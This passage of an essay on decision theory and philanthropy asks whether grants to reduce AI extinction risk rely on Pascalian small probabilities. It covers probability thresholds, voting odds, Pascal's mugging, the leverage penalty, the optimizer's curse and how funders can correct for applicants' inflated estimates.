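An individual donor has a much smaller chance of preventing a catastrophe. At the running example's price of $100 million per basis point, a $1,000 donation has a one-in-a-billion chance of doing so, which falls to about one in 200 billion if the price is $20 billion per basis point.

Whether these chances are too small to count depends on the donor's threshold for ignoring small probabilities. The section before last gave thresholds from Buffon, Condorcet and Monton. In *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025), the philosopher David Thorstad mentions the mathematician Émile Borel's threshold of one in a million. The table shows the smallest gift that would reach each threshold, assuming constant returns.

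| Threshold | Probability | Gift needed at $100 million per basis point | Gift needed at $20 billion per basis point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffon | 1 in 10,000 | $100 million | $20 billion |
| Condorcet | 1 in 144,768 | $6.9 million | $1.4 billion |
| Borel | 1 in a million | $1 million | $200 million |
| Monton | 1 in 2 quadrillion | A twentieth of a cent | 10 cents |

Most donors will never give enough to reach Buffon's threshold, while almost anyone can reach Monton's. We therefore need a reason to prefer one threshold before we can use them to decide whether AI safety grants are Pascalian.

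Evie's odds are unusual. If $1,000 bought only a one in a trillion trillion chance of deciding whether humanity survives, removing a basis point of risk would cost about as much as the world economy produces in a billion years. Even asteroid detection, which looked prohibitively expensive by Greaves and MacAskill's figures, is nearly three million times cheaper. Evie's case is useful for testing a theory, but it isn't a realistic description of AI safety.

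In *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* (2022), Gregory Lewis argues from everyday precautions that Pascalian worries are out of place at probabilities of one in a million or above. People routinely guard against dangers with odds between one in 1,000 and one in a million, and consider this prudent. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 hours of flight, and engine failures cause fatal crashes on fewer than one flight in a million. Pilots still rehearse what to do if an engine fails, and passengers would be alarmed to learn that their pilot had skipped the training. Lewis leaves open how far below one in a million Pascalian worries begin.

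The comparison with aviation is imperfect because airlines operate millions of flights a year, so their precautions reliably save lives. Grants to prevent extinction don't average out over many cases like this. Lewis's example of asteroid defence is closer, since there is only one Earth to protect. The chance that an asteroid capable of ending civilisation will hit Earth is roughly one in a million to one in 10 million per century, yet most people seem glad that astronomers look for them.

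Lewis also recognises that the same precaution can fall above or below a threshold, depending on how we divide it up. By his rough figures, someone who crosses a road without looking has about an eight-in-a-million chance of serious injury. Doing so every day for 70 years would raise the chance to nearly one in five. He therefore suggests asking whether the chance is at least one in a million on some reasonable way of dividing the activity. A donor with $1,000 could pass this test at $100 million per basis point if she counted herself among 1,000 similar donors, but she would have to justify choosing that group.

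### The comparison with voting

People vote despite having a tiny chance of deciding the election, and Robert Wiblin used this to defend work on existential risk in *If elections aren't a Pascal's mugging, existential risk shouldn't be either* (2012). He estimated that a volunteer in an American presidential campaign has between a 1 in 10 million and a 1 in 100,000 chance of changing the result. He guessed that a talented person who spent their life trying to prevent a global catastrophe would have a chance only ten to 100 times smaller, with far more at stake. People may doubt that campaigning is worth the effort, but Wiblin had never heard anyone reject it just because it combines a low probability with a high payoff. He saw no point between the two cases at which expected value should stop applying.

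Voting allows a more exact comparison. Wiblin's later article for 80,000 Hours, *If you care about social impact, why is voting important?*, puts the chance that one vote in a competitive district changes a close national election at between one in a million and one in 10 million. To get a one-in-10-million chance of being decisive in AI safety, a donor would have to give $100,000 at $100 million per basis point, or $20 million at $20 billion per basis point. A $1 million grant therefore has better odds than a one-in-10-million vote only at the lower price, while a $1,000 gift has worse odds at both.

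The article explains the election figures by starting with a five-member committee. If four members each vote at random, they split two against two 37.5% of the time. A coin toss would otherwise settle the tie, so the fifth vote changes the result in half of those cases, or about 19% of the time. With 16 other voters the chance falls to about 10%, and with 32 to about 7%. Real voters don't choose at random, so for national elections statisticians use opinion polls and the past errors of similar polls to simulate the election many times, then count how often one vote in a given state would change the winner.

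A donor considering AI safety grants can use the same general method, estimating what the whole field achieves and then working out her share, as in the $2 billion example above. But she has no data comparable to the many past elections used to build polling models, because nobody has observed how often safety work prevents a catastrophe.

The philosopher Richard Chappell thinks this is the difference that matters. In a comment on Lewis's essay, he suggests that even a one-in-a-trillion chance is not Pascalian if good evidence supports it, as it might for a new asteroid-tracking programme. He is suspicious of probabilities that somebody has more or less made up, since they could be wrong by many orders of magnitude. Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* similarly argues that our evidence is usually too coarse for us to assign very unlikely outcomes a definite probability,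 and that this sometimes justifies treating them as impossible.

Lewis prefers to lower the estimate and then take it seriously. This seems better when a donor has some evidence that a grant would help. Suppose she thinks the grant's chance of being decisive is equally likely to be one in a million or zero. The average is one in two million, and rounding that down to zero would ignore a possibility she thinks is as likely as not. But the policy is much harder to follow when she has no idea how far to lower the estimate.

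Donors, like voters, can also do harm. 80,000 Hours considers the objection that in a close election about half the voters disagree with you, so you may well be backing the worse candidate. If you are 75% confident of your choice, your vote is worth half as much as if you were certain, because the 25% chance of doing harm offsets part of the expected benefit. A donor who is 75% confident that a research project would make AI safer should discount it by the same amount, if a mistake would do as much harm as success would do good.

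People's willingness to vote gives only limited support for long shots. In a safe state such as California, the model puts the odds of one vote deciding the election at around one in 100 trillion, yet millions of people vote there. They must have other reasons, such as civic duty or loyalty to a party. Voting also takes little effort, whereas a donor who makes the extinction grant gives up the chance to save 200 lives. The comparison shows that a chance of one in 10 million can be worth acting on, but not that the extinction grant is worth that sacrifice.

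### Counting only people alive today

A donor can compare those costs without relying on astronomical numbers of future people. With 8 billion people alive, lowering the risk of extinction by one basis point saves 800,000 lives in expectation. The table shows the cost per expected life saved.

| Price per basis point | Cost per present life saved, on average |
|---|---|
| $100 million | $125 |
| $4 billion | $5,000 |
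| $20 billion | $25,000 |

The health programme in the running example also costs $5,000 per life, so the extinction grant is the better buy at any price below $4 billion per basis point, even if future generations count for nothing. The grant's payoff would then be at most the lives of everyone now alive, which is still enormous by ordinary standards.

Counting years of life favours the health programme. Lewis (2018) estimates in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* that if everyone died tomorrow, they would lose an average of 32.5 years. A young child saved from malaria might gain about 70. On this measure, the extinction grant is better only if reducing the risk by a basis point costs less than about $1.9 billion. If the catastrophe is decades away, the cost would have to be even lower, because many people alive today will have died of other causes by then.

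Lewis made his own estimate with cautious figures. He assumed a 1% risk of extinction over the century, spread evenly across the years, and that spending $1 billion in a year would cut that year's risk by one-hundredth. On average, the money would save about 330,000 years of life. His mean cost of $9,200 per year of life is higher than the roughly $3,000 found by dividing $1 billion by the average benefit, because he averaged the cost across simulations.

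Either figure is far above the roughly $70 per year of life that the health programme would cost. Lewis concludes that preventing extinction is unlikely to be the best use of money for someone who counts only present people, though it compares well with extra spending on healthcare in rich countries. If the starting risk were 10% instead of 1%, with the same proportional reduction, the cost would fall to about $300. One commenter assumed that AI posed a 10% risk within 50 years and that $1 billion of research would cut that risk by one-hundredth, which gives $125 per life. Those assumptions imply a price of $100 million per basis point.

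Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, make a similar argument for public spending. They propose a set of measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters that would cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years. They expect the measures to lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points over the decade. The calculation then runs as follows:

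1. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of the world's population, so each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 percentage points.
2. Across 330 million Americans, this saves about 181,500 lives in expectation.
3. At $7 million per life, the lowest figure that the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If the benefit arrives only after ten years, discounting at 7% a year reduces its value to $646 billion.

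About 80% of this benefit, or $517 billion, would go to Americans alive today, so the measures are worth their cost even without counting future generations or foreigners. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more likely, which would make the case much stronger. But the 0.1-point figure is a judgement, and AI accounts for at most $10 billion of the projected cost.

The measures may be worth funding for a government but not for a donor. If spending $400 billion on them reduced the risk by 0.1 percentage points, they would save 5 million lives worldwide in expectation, at $80,000 each. If it reduced the risk by 0.5 points, each life would cost $16,000. That is cheap for a government that values a life at $7 million, but a donor could save three times as many people for the same money through the health programme.

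### Doubts about the long future

Many people who work on existential risk do count future generations, and their case depends on how long humanity would survive after escaping the present danger. Thorstad thinks this case often relies on the "time of perils" hypothesis. The strong form is that existential risk is very high now, perhaps 10% to 20% this century, but will fall by a factor of 10,000 to 100,000 within a few centuries and then stay low for a million years or more.

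A simple model shows how much the hypothesis matters. Suppose every century carries the same risk of extinction, r, and each century that humanity survives is worth v. The expected value of the future is then

(1 − r)v + (1 − r)²v + (1 − r)³v + … = v(1 − r)/r

If r is 20%, the future is worth four centuries. Removing all of this century's risk raises that only to five, because humanity still faces the same risk in every later century. If the risk instead drops to one in 100,000 per century after this century, surviving this century is worth 100,000 centuries, and removing the 20% risk adds 20,000.

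Chappell replies that a donor doesn't have to believe the hypothesis for it to affect her decision. If she gives it a 1% chance, it adds 200 centuries on average, far more than the one century she would expect without it. To dismiss the long future, a critic must show that the hypothesis is extremely unlikely, not just that the evidence is inconclusive.

Thorstad questions the starting probability of 1% for the time of perils hypothesis. The hypothesis combines several demanding claims, and he thinks their joint probability might be far below one in 100,000. He argues that there are countless bold claims about the far future, and since most are incompatible with one another, most must have very low probabilities. For example, he would give a chance below one in 10¹⁰⁰ to a future in which everyone has to listen to endless Christmas carols. Chappell answers that the time of perils is much more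 credible than that, and that he was explaining how expected value works, not defending a particular number.

The disagreement is therefore mainly about evidence. If the time of perils hypothesis has a one-in-10,000 chance of being true, it adds two centuries in this model, about as much as the ordinary case for survival. More broadly, Thorstad raises several doubts of this kind, each of which lowers the estimated value of preventing extinction by a few orders of magnitude. A donor can answer each doubt by saying that the optimistic view has at least a small chance of being right, but each time she does, she has to discount the estimated value by that small chance.

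These doubts can also turn an ordinary long shot into a Pascalian one. Suppose the time of perils hypothesis has a one-in-10,000 chance of being true. A grant with a one-in-a-million chance of preventing extinction then has only a one-in-10-billion chance of securing a very long future. If reducing extinction risk by one basis point costs $20 billion, a $1,000 gift has a one-in-2-quadrillion chance of securing that future, which is Monton's threshold.

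Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* reaches the related conclusion that the case for focusing on the far future looks strong if we simply maximise expected value, but on some plausible views depends on minuscule probabilities of astronomical payoffs. The further ahead we look, the harder it is to predict whether an action will still make a difference, because later events may cancel its effect. For example, humanity could survive one catastrophe only to be destroyed by another. If the chance of such an event is one in 1,000 each year, the benefit of preventing extinction lasts 1,000 years on average. If a donor also gives a 1% chance to a much safer future, in which the benefit lasts 10 million years, the average rises to about 101,000 years, and 99% of it comes from that unlikely future.

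A donor who counts only people alive today can accept all of this, because she only needs the benefit to last for the rest of their lives. But she still has to consider Thorstad's other doubt, whether AI poses a large near-term risk that money can reduce. If reducing that risk by one basis point costs $20 billion rather than $100 million, she should fund the health programme. She can work that out with ordinary arithmetic, without deciding which probabilities are too small to count.

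## How inflated claims can exploit a risk-neutral funder

A funder who compares grants by expected value must estimate what each would achieve, and much of her information comes from applicants, who therefore have a reason to exaggerate. Even if none do, she will tend to pick projects whose value she has overestimated.

### Pascal's mugging

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, described an extreme case in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). A stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to simulate and kill an unimaginably large number of people if he doesn't get it. The stranger is almost certainly lying, but if the number is large enough, someone who maximises expected value should pay him.

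In *Pascal's mugging* (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom shows how the stranger can work out what to promise. An unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and offers to bring back ten times its contents the next day. Pascal gives him a one-in-1,000 chance of keeping his word, so the mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times the contents. Pascal sensibly replies that he is much less likely to receive a sum that large. The mugger then claims to have magic powers, and asks how likely it is that he has them and will keep any promise, however generous. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion. The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, so the mugger promises him 1,000 quadrillion happy days. The expected value of that promise is 100 happy days, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

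Pascal loses because he gives the same probability to every promise, whatever its size. His earlier reply was safer because he doubted larger promises more. But this protects him only if the probability he gives falls at least as fast as the prize rises.

Suppose a stranger asks a donor for $5,000, enough to save one life through the health programme, and claims he can save N lives with it. The table shows how many lives she should expect him to save under three rules for setting her credence in his claim.

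| Lives claimed (N) | Credence of 1/√N | Credence of 1/N | Credence of 1/N² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 1 | 0.000001 |
| 1 trillion | 1 million | 1 | 1 in a trillion |

Suppose a risk-neutral funder's credence that a man will keep a promise to save N people is 1/√N. If he promises to save a trillion people, she is 99.9999% sure that he won't, yet she values his offer at a million lives. He can make any offer ten times as attractive by adding two zeros to the number. If her credence is instead 1/N, he gains nothing by exaggerating, and if it is 1/N², exaggerating makes his offer less attractive.

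A general preference for simple explanations doesn't make credence fall fast enough to offset the growing prize. One common way to express that preference is to halve a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit of information needed to describe it. This penalty might cancel a prize of 10¹⁰⁰ lives, since that would take only about 332 bits. But the mugger can describe a vastly larger number, such as 10 to the power of 10¹⁰⁰, in a few more words, so the prize can grow much faster than the complexity of the claim.

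A mugger doesn't need to claim magical powers either. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a man in a pub asks for a pint and supports his request with plausible facts about the long-term future and the tiny chance that an everyday act will affect it.

### The leverage penalty

The economist Robin Hanson proposed a reason why credence should fall in proportion to the prize, and Yudkowsky develops it in *Pascal's Muggle* (2013). Very few people can each decide the fate of a great many others. Suppose that at most ten people's decisions settle any one person's fate. If a fraction f of the population each settle the fate of N people, then an average of fN people settle each person's fate. Since fN cannot exceed 10, f cannot exceed 10/N. Someone who knows nothing special about herself should therefore assign a probability of at most 10/N to being one of the people who decide the fate of N others.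 Multiplying that probability by N, she should expect to save at most ten people, however many the mugger promises.

Yudkowsky calls this a leverage penalty. One of several difficulties he raises is that it seems to rule out learning from evidence. Suppose the mugger tears open the sky to prove his powers. If the listener first gave his promise a chance of one in 10 to the power of 10¹⁰⁰, nothing she could see in a lifetime would make it likely. She would also have to reject a well-tested theory of physics if it implied that humanity could have that many descendants, because people alive today would then have too much influence.

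Evidence can still change how the listener acts. If the torn sky is a billion times more likely when the mugger is honest, her credence rises by a factor of about a billion, and so does the expected number of lives. She then pays, and how much she would pay depends on the strength of his evidence, not the size of his promise. Yudkowsky finds this reasoning suspiciously clever, since she hands over the money while almost certain that it will do no good. He would rather conclude that his original probability was wrong.

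The leverage penalty can also leave the mugger's offer with too much expected value. With a credence of exactly 1/N, paying the mugger five dollars saves one life on average, which is a thousand times cheaper than saving one through the health programme. There are infinitely many possible promises of this kind, and their expected values add up without limit. Yudkowsky therefore combines the leverage penalty with the penalty for complexity.

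Another problem is that the counting argument is about people, while Bostrom's mugger offers all the happy days to Pascal himself. To cover this case, we would have to count days instead of people, and it is less obvious why one person could not control a vast number of his own days.

A deeper objection is that we should not choose our beliefs to avoid an unwelcome decision. Hanson's counting argument partly answers this by giving a reason for the low credence that has nothing to do with the five dollars. *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness*, a forum essay, defends extreme confidence that the mugger is lying or mistaken as the most promising way to justify refusing him. According to the essay, a donor with such beliefs may still take some long shots, and evidence could persuade her that she really can have a huge effect.

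Evidence about who the funder is could let AI safety grants overcome the leverage penalty. With 8 billion lives at stake, the limit of 10/N is about one in 800 million, and the extinction grant's one-in-a-million chance is 800 times higher. But the limit applies to someone about whom we know nothing, and far fewer than one person in 800 has $1 million to spend on AI safety. If the people who settle humanity's fate are likely to be in that small group, belonging to it could be enough evidence to close the gap. Yudkowsky argues similarly that most of the improbability of affecting the far future comes from living on Earth so early, and that we have excellent evidence that we do. He also warns that applying his argument to actual charities is probably a bad idea.

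### Honest mistakes

A funder can lose money in much the same way when nobody is trying to take it. Russell (2022), in *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, continues Bostrom's story by having a friend ask Pascal how well he can estimate tiny probabilities. People's errors in such estimates are often multiplicative. If the true chance is one in a million, someone might be equally likely to estimate one in 10 million, one in a million or one in 100,000. Although these errors are symmetric in multiplicative terms, the average of the three estimates is 3.7 in a million. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of a factor of ten, the average estimate is about 14 times the true chance.

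Pascal can allow for such errors, though the result is strange. In one of Russell's examples, half of all muggers have a one in 10¹⁶ chance of being honest and half have a one in 10²⁰ chance, but Pascal can only guess which kind he has met. His guesses are no better than chance, so the true average is about one in 2 × 10¹⁶ whichever he guesses. He is therefore too optimistic by a factor of about two when he guesses the higher probability, and too pessimistic by a factor of about 5,000 when he guesses the lower one. If muggers set their promises by his guesses, he should be more willing to pay the ones who seem less trustworthy. Allowing for his errors also can't protect him from every mugger, because the correction is always finite and a large enough promise can overcome it.

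### The optimizer's curse

Choosing among several options adds to the problem. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that the option with the highest estimate will usually turn out worse than its estimate, even if each estimate is unbiased. That option is likely to be one that the estimator happened to overrate.

The forum entry *Optimizer's curse* quotes an example in which three options are each worth exactly zero and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average. With 100 options, the highest would average about 2.5. So if 100 projects would each save 500 lives and the errors had a standard deviation of 200, the best-looking project would appear to save about 1,000.

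The curse is weaker when some options really are much better than others, because the best one is then chosen on merit more often. Smith and Winkler published a correction in 2007 that replaced faulty simulation results with new ones, which confirmed this pattern.

Multiplicative errors make the curse much worse. Suppose 100 AI safety projects, each costing $1 million, would each reduce the risk of extinction by one in a billion. Each saves eight lives in expectation, far fewer than the health programme's 200. If the errors in the estimates have a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, the highest estimate will typically be about 300 times too high, and the funder will think she has found a project that saves about 2,400 lives.

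If she had to fund one of these 100 projects, the mistake would do no harm, since they are equally good. It matters because she compares the winner with something she can measure more accurately. Suppose she compares ten health programmes that each save 200 people, with errors of 20, and ten AI projects that each save 150, with errors of 100. On average, the best-looking health programme will appear to save about 231 people, and the best-looking AI project about 304. A commenter on the forum post *The optimizer's curse and wrong-way reductions* worries that something like this happens when people compare AI safety research with cash transfers to the poor.

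### Adjusting for noisy estimates

Holden Karnofsky proposed a correction in GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011). He compares a restaurant with three reviews averaging five stars to one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the second rating more. The website BeerAdvocate adjusts for this by adding ten imaginary reviews to each beer, all at the site's average score of 3.66. If we rated the restaurants this way, the first would score about 3.97 and the second about 4.70.

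For charities, Karnofsky combines an estimate with a prior, meaning what the funder believed about similar projects before she saw it. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, worked out the mathematics. If both the prior and the errors follow a normal distribution, then

adjusted estimate = (μ/τ² + x/σ²) ÷ (1/τ² + 1/σ²)

Here μ is the average value of similar projects, τ is the standard deviation of their true values, x is the new estimate and σ is the standard deviation of its error. The less reliable the estimate, the closer the result is to μ.

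Suppose an applicant claims to be 1,000 times as effective as a typical project. In powers of ten, the typical project is at 0 and the claim is at 3. If true effectiveness has a spread of half an order of magnitude and the estimate has an error of one order, the prior gets a weight of 4 and the claim a weight of 1. The adjusted estimate is (4 × 0 + 1 × 3) ÷ 5 = 0.6, which makes the applicant about four times as effective as a typical project (10^0.6 ≈ 4).

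Fourfold is the median of the funder's revised beliefs. A risk-neutral funder should use the mean, which is about 6.8-fold because the possibility of much larger advantages raises it. If two independent estimates both showed a thousandfold advantage, the median would rise to tenfold. Karnofsky accordingly trusts a conclusion much more when several unrelated lines of analysis support it.

A funder with many proposals can estimate some of these figures from the proposals themselves. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a statistician's blog post, describes both Smith and Winkler's paper and one the statistician co-wrote a year later as using hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which estimates the average and the spread from the whole set of options. Suppose the scores for all proposals have a variance of 1.25, measured in squared orders of magnitude. If independent reviews of the same proposals suggest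 that errors account for 1 of this, real differences account for the other 0.25, which is a standard deviation of half an order of magnitude, as in the example. But if the reviewers share a mistaken assumption, their agreement will make the errors look smaller than they are.

Karnofsky applies the same formula to the mugger. He sets the prior mean at zero and its standard deviation at one, and assumes that a claim of X has an error as large as X. The adjusted value is then X/(X² + 1). The table compares this with the adjusted value when the error stays at one for every claim.

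| Claim (X) | Adjusted value if the error stays at 1 | Adjusted value if the error equals the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 5 | About 0.1 |
| 100 | 50 | About 0.01 |

The correction therefore protects a funder from the mugger only if his claims become less reliable as they grow. That assumption is reasonable for someone who can name any number he likes, but a funder who applied it to careful research would dismiss good evidence of a large effect.

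### When the correction fails

The formula assumes that extremely good projects are extremely rare. In a comment on Karnofsky's post, the philosopher Toby Ord agreed that estimates need adjusting but argued that normal and log-normal priors are wrong for cases like the mugging. These priors don't quite fit health programmes either, since some do harm and others save more money than they cost.

A small change in the prior can greatly change the result. Suppose the funder thinks there is a 1% chance that the applicant's project belongs to an exceptional group, whose projects are typically 1,000 times as good as the rest and have the same half-order spread. After seeing the thousandfold estimate, she should raise that chance to about 27%. The project is then worth about 460 typical projects in expectation, instead of 6.8. People who favour existential risk work often believe it is such a group,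 so they can accept Karnofsky's formula and reject his conclusion.

It is also unclear which projects count as similar. Karnofsky asks whether the prior for a deworming charity should come from other deworming charities, health charities or charities in general. Another commenter, David Barry, started with an estimate of $100 per life saved for treating parasitic worms and assumed it described a charity in the top 5%. A typical charity would then save a life for about $4,500 if the middle 95% of such charities vary in cost-effectiveness by a factor of 10,000, but for about $260 if they vary by a factor of ten.

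Applicants may also change their claims in response to the correction. In the thousandfold example, an applicant who exaggerates by another factor of ten still raises her adjusted score by about 60%. A funder who expects everyone to exaggerate tenfold can divide every claim by ten, but will then undervalue any honest applicants by the same factor.

### What an AI safety applicant can exaggerate

Applicants for AI safety grants cannot gain an advantage over one another by stressing how terrible extinction would be, because the stakes are the same for all of them. If a funder counts 10¹⁶ future people instead of the 8 billion alive today, the estimated value of every grant to prevent extinction rises by a factor of more than a million, but the grants' ranking stays the same. For exaggeration to help an applicant beat another AI project, she has to exaggerate how much her own project would reduce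 the risk.

However, exaggerated stakes can draw money away from other causes. Exaggerated estimates of the total risk from AI can do the same if the funder assumes that safety work removes a fixed share of that risk. She can limit this by choosing one figure for the stakes and one for the total risk before she reads any proposals.

An AI safety applicant also cannot claim to remove more risk than there is. If the risk of extinction is 10%, the largest possible claim is 100,000 times the reduction in the running example, which still leaves plenty of room for exaggeration. If a $1 million project would really save eight lives in expectation, the applicant needs to overstate its effect only slightly more than 25-fold to make it look better than the health programme.

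A funder can test applicants' claims by adding them up. If 1,000 applicants each claim to reduce a 10% risk by 0.1 percentage points, their claims total 100 points, ten times the entire risk. If the funder thinks the whole group could realistically remove one point, the claims are 100 times too high on average.

The funder can run a similar check on a single proposal. If $1 million removed 0.1 points, the roughly $1.85 billion forecast for AI safety in 2026 would remove 185 points at the same rate. The applicant must therefore think the project is far better than average, and the funder can ask why.

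Applicants' claims can add up to more than their projects could achieve together, even if nobody has exaggerated. Suppose each project would remove 1% of the remaining risk. The first would lower a 10% risk by 0.1 percentage points, so every applicant could truthfully claim that its project would do that much if it were the only one funded. A thousand such claims would total 100 points, but the projects together would remove slightly less than 10, and the last would contribute almost nothing. Claims can also overlap when projects depend on one another. If ten teams each build an essential part of a safeguard that lowers the risk by one point, each can truthfully say that the full reduction depends on its work.

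The funder should therefore ask what each project would add to the others she expects to go ahead. She can also set a total for the field, such as one percentage point, and divide it among proposals by relative merit. If every applicant exaggerates tenfold, their shares don't change. But one applicant who exaggerates while the rest are honest still gains, so the funder also needs a way to judge individual claims.

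GiveWell has found evidence of inflated estimates in global health. Its *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry* reports major problems in one of the most prominent sources of cost-effectiveness estimates for aid. Karnofsky also wrote that the more GiveWell investigated an estimate, the more unwarranted optimism it tended to find. Neither statement shows that anyone exaggerated on purpose, and neither concerns AI, where nobody can check a claimed reduction in extinction risk against the actual reduction.

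### Defences that keep risk neutrality

Karnofsky's correction favours well-supported estimates over higher but shakier ones. This might look like risk or ambiguity aversion, but Ord pointed out that it is compatible with maximising expected value, provided the funder calculates expected value correctly. Amodei thought Karnofsky was making a broader practical point, that rules of thumb and intuition often serve this goal better than explicit calculation.

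A funder who is risk-averse about her own impact would also be vulnerable to exaggeration. With r(q) = q², she would make the extinction grant only if it reduced the risk by at least about one in 6,300, so an applicant who knew this could claim a reduction of one in 6,000.

Another defence is to cap the weight of weakly supported claims. *The best cause will disappoint you*, a forum post, quotes a description of "cluster thinking", in which a shaky argument that one cause is 100,000 times as promising as another gets no more weight than an argument that it is ten times as promising. If a funder gives the argument a 5% chance of being right, it adds 5,000 times the other cause's value to her calculation without the cap, but only 0.5 times with it. Claiming more than a tenfold advantage then gains nothing. The cap is compatible with risk neutrality if she uses it because she doesn't believe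 larger claims, but not if she would apply it even to a proven 100,000-fold advantage, because she would then be limiting how much she values good outcomes.

A risk-neutral funder can also refuse, as a policy, to fund projects because of unsupported claims about their benefits. One commenter on Yudkowsky's original post pointed out that once word got around that someone gave in to huge threats, anybody could exploit him. The funder should take this into account, since paying one exaggerator encourages others. The policy works well for ordinary grants, but a mugger can always promise enough to outweigh the harm of future muggings unless the funder's credence in his promises falls as fast as they grow.

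Track records help only when the funder can observe success, so a funder cannot use them to test claims about extinction risk. Coefficient Giving looks for people who have done well before, and its staff forecast how likely grants are to succeed and check the results. But a funder would need results from roughly 700 projects given a 10% chance of success to have an 80% chance of detecting that such projects actually succeed only 7% of the time.

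Paying in stages lets a funder learn about a project before committing the full amount. Suppose one in ten applicants with an impressive claim has a project that is as good as it sounds. Funding all ten at $1 million each costs $10 million for one good project. The funder could instead give each applicant $100,000 and pay the remaining $900,000 only to those who reach an early milestone. If 80% of the good projects and 20% of the others reach it, she spends about $4.2 million per good project that she fully funds, a saving that a risk-neutral funder should welcome. Coefficient Giving did something similar when it backed the "Yes In My Backyard" movement, which campaigns for more housing. Earlier reform efforts had repeatedly failed, and Coefficient Giving increased its support after the first activists proved unexpectedly credible and influential.

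For AI safety, a milestone could be a working method for detecting deception in AI systems, or a developer's decision to adopt one. Applicants would then have to produce something an outsider could check, although its effect on extinction risk would still be a guess.
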